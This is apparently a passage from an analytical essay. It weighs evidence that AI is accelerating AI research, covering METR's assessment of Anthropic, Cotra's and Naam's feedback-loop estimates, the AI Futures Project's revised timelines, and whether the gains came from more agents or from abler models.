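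Google's figures are a reason not to treat AI's share of code as a measure of progress. If a large share were enough to speed up research, Google's index should have accelerated too. However, The News International reported that by the end of November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The situation may have changed within weeks, or he may have been using the term for help that the October report treated as too small to count. He gave no figure that would show which is right.

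### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence, works backward through Kwa's chain in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If capabilities improve twice as fast and compute grows as before, software must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. The index gives a similar figure. If software used to supply half of the 15 points a year and compute still supplies the other half, software now supplies about 21.5 points instead of 7.5, or 2.9 times as many.

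Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty, she takes software progress to be two to three times as fast, which requires a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. This brings her estimate of the required increase in labour to around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

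These figures refer to a serial speed-up, meaning that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything faster, including reading, thinking and meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold speed-up as staff doing four hours of work every hour without tiring. Its author thought even that was very unlikely for Anthropic in April. Staff reports are poor evidence by themselves, and METR had earlier criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. But the range calculated from the 45-fold increase in code includes Cotra's tenfold figure.

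Cotra next argues that better AI helps researchers work even faster, so they build better AI sooner. If this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The evidence for this step is much weaker. A company can speed up once and then stay at the new pace, and Cotra's own point about easy improvements explains how. If researchers need an ever larger boost from AI to keep progress at twice its old pace, their productivity could rise steeply without progress getting any faster.

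Patel bases part of his case for acceleration on AI's recent results in mathematics. AI systems have solved many famous problems but so far have shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Mathematicians care about those abilities because they want to understand their subject. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or the model smarter, so Patel expects skill at well-specified problems to be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. He also thinks much of AI research is persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, researchers might have invented the transformer two years earlier, since some of the ideas behind it were already known. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months.

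He is probably right that AI research needs less theory than mathematics does. But in comparing them, he gives too little weight to the computing power needed to check a new method, which may take a large training run.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. He expects very rapid progress, but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his case, written in September, was that progress showed no signs of acceleration. METR's report five weeks later is good evidence against that claim, but it doesn't refute his estimate of the loop's strength, because a weak loop can also speed up progress for a while.

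Recent figures allow a rough check against Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining loop, which is 15 percent more research effort per index point, or about 7 percent if software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in output in March 2026 and about a twelvefold gain by the autumn. At 29 points a year, the capability index rose about 17 points in between, so each point raised output by about 6.7 percent. After allowing for experiments with Greenblatt's formula, each point raised research effort by about 3.6 percent. The loop would then be two to four times too weak to sustain itself. Naam reached the same conclusion but found a much larger gap. The check depends on two sets of self-reports that may not be comparable, and the effect of each point could grow as AI takes over more of the work.

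### A forecast built on one company

The AI Futures Project hardly changed its forecast in August, but on 10 November it brought its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

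They call METR's report the "single biggest source" of the change. From it they derive the same 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI as in the first row of the table, which puts progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then forecast the date in several ways:

| Method | Date when AI can replace the human researchers |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
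| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among the methods is less reassuring because an error in Anthropic's data could move several of the dates together. The first method uses METR's estimate directly, and the fourth uses Anthropic's own ratings. The first method's February date also comes from simulations that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November, and the forecasters have not yet worked out why the model was wrong.

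The result also depends heavily on which of METR's figures is right. METR's estimate of the AI speed-up is about 1.3-fold when it includes other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15- to 1.3-fold for 2026, so this figure would hardly have surprised him. If the lower figure is right, most of the reason for moving the forecast disappears. Lifland and colleagues also considered other evidence, and even the staff reports, which give the latest date, point to 2028. But nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell which figure is closer to the truth.

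### More agents or abler ones

The published records show companies running more agents and getting better work from each one. According to Patel, the tenth of OpenAI researchers who used agents most went from about $1,000 worth of use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Udinmwen reports that some were using $23,000 worth a day by November.

The models' ability was rising just as quickly. Tom's Hardware describes an internal test in which Anthropic asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. Running more agents elsewhere in the company cannot explain these results, although the newer models may have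 used more tokens on each attempt.

The timing of the rise in code is also evidence that it came from more capable models rather than more agents. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when staff probably had access to Mythos Preview. A better model would explain such an abrupt change. But it would also give people a reason to run more agents, so capability and the number of agents could have risen together.

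Cotra goes further and says Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Davidson and Houlden's exponents allow for such a speed-up through hiring, but they also imply that a given increase in researchers' speed helps more than the same increase in their number. Tripling the pace of software research would take about 39 times as many researchers, or the same number working nine times as fast. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would fall far short of a 39-fold increase if each were worth one person's day. Numbers alone therefore seem a poor explanation of a large speed-up, unless an agent's day is worth much more than a person's, which would itself be a gain in speed or ability.

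AI companies almost certainly hold data that could separate the two effects:

- Agent use by model and by week. In weeks when the model stays the same, only the amount of use changes. If use doubles and researchers find 10 percent more improvements, the λ of the extra agents is about 0.14. If they find 80 percent more, it is about 0.85.
- The date on which staff received each new model, which METR saw for unreleased models too. A company could compare the improvements found just before and just after that date, in teams that used the same number of tokens.
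- The results of older models on current research tasks. If last year's model matches the new one when it has ten times the token budget, more copies can stand in for abler ones on those tasks.
- The source of each saving in inference compute. This would show how much of the growth in the number of agents came from the agents' own work and how much from new chips.

METR excludes only faster growth in *training* compute as a cause of the acceleration, which leaves open growth in the compute used to run AI agents. If Anthropic could run many more agents mainly because it had bought more chips, AI may well account for 80 percent of the acceleration, but much of that gain would stop growing once the supply of chips stopped growing.
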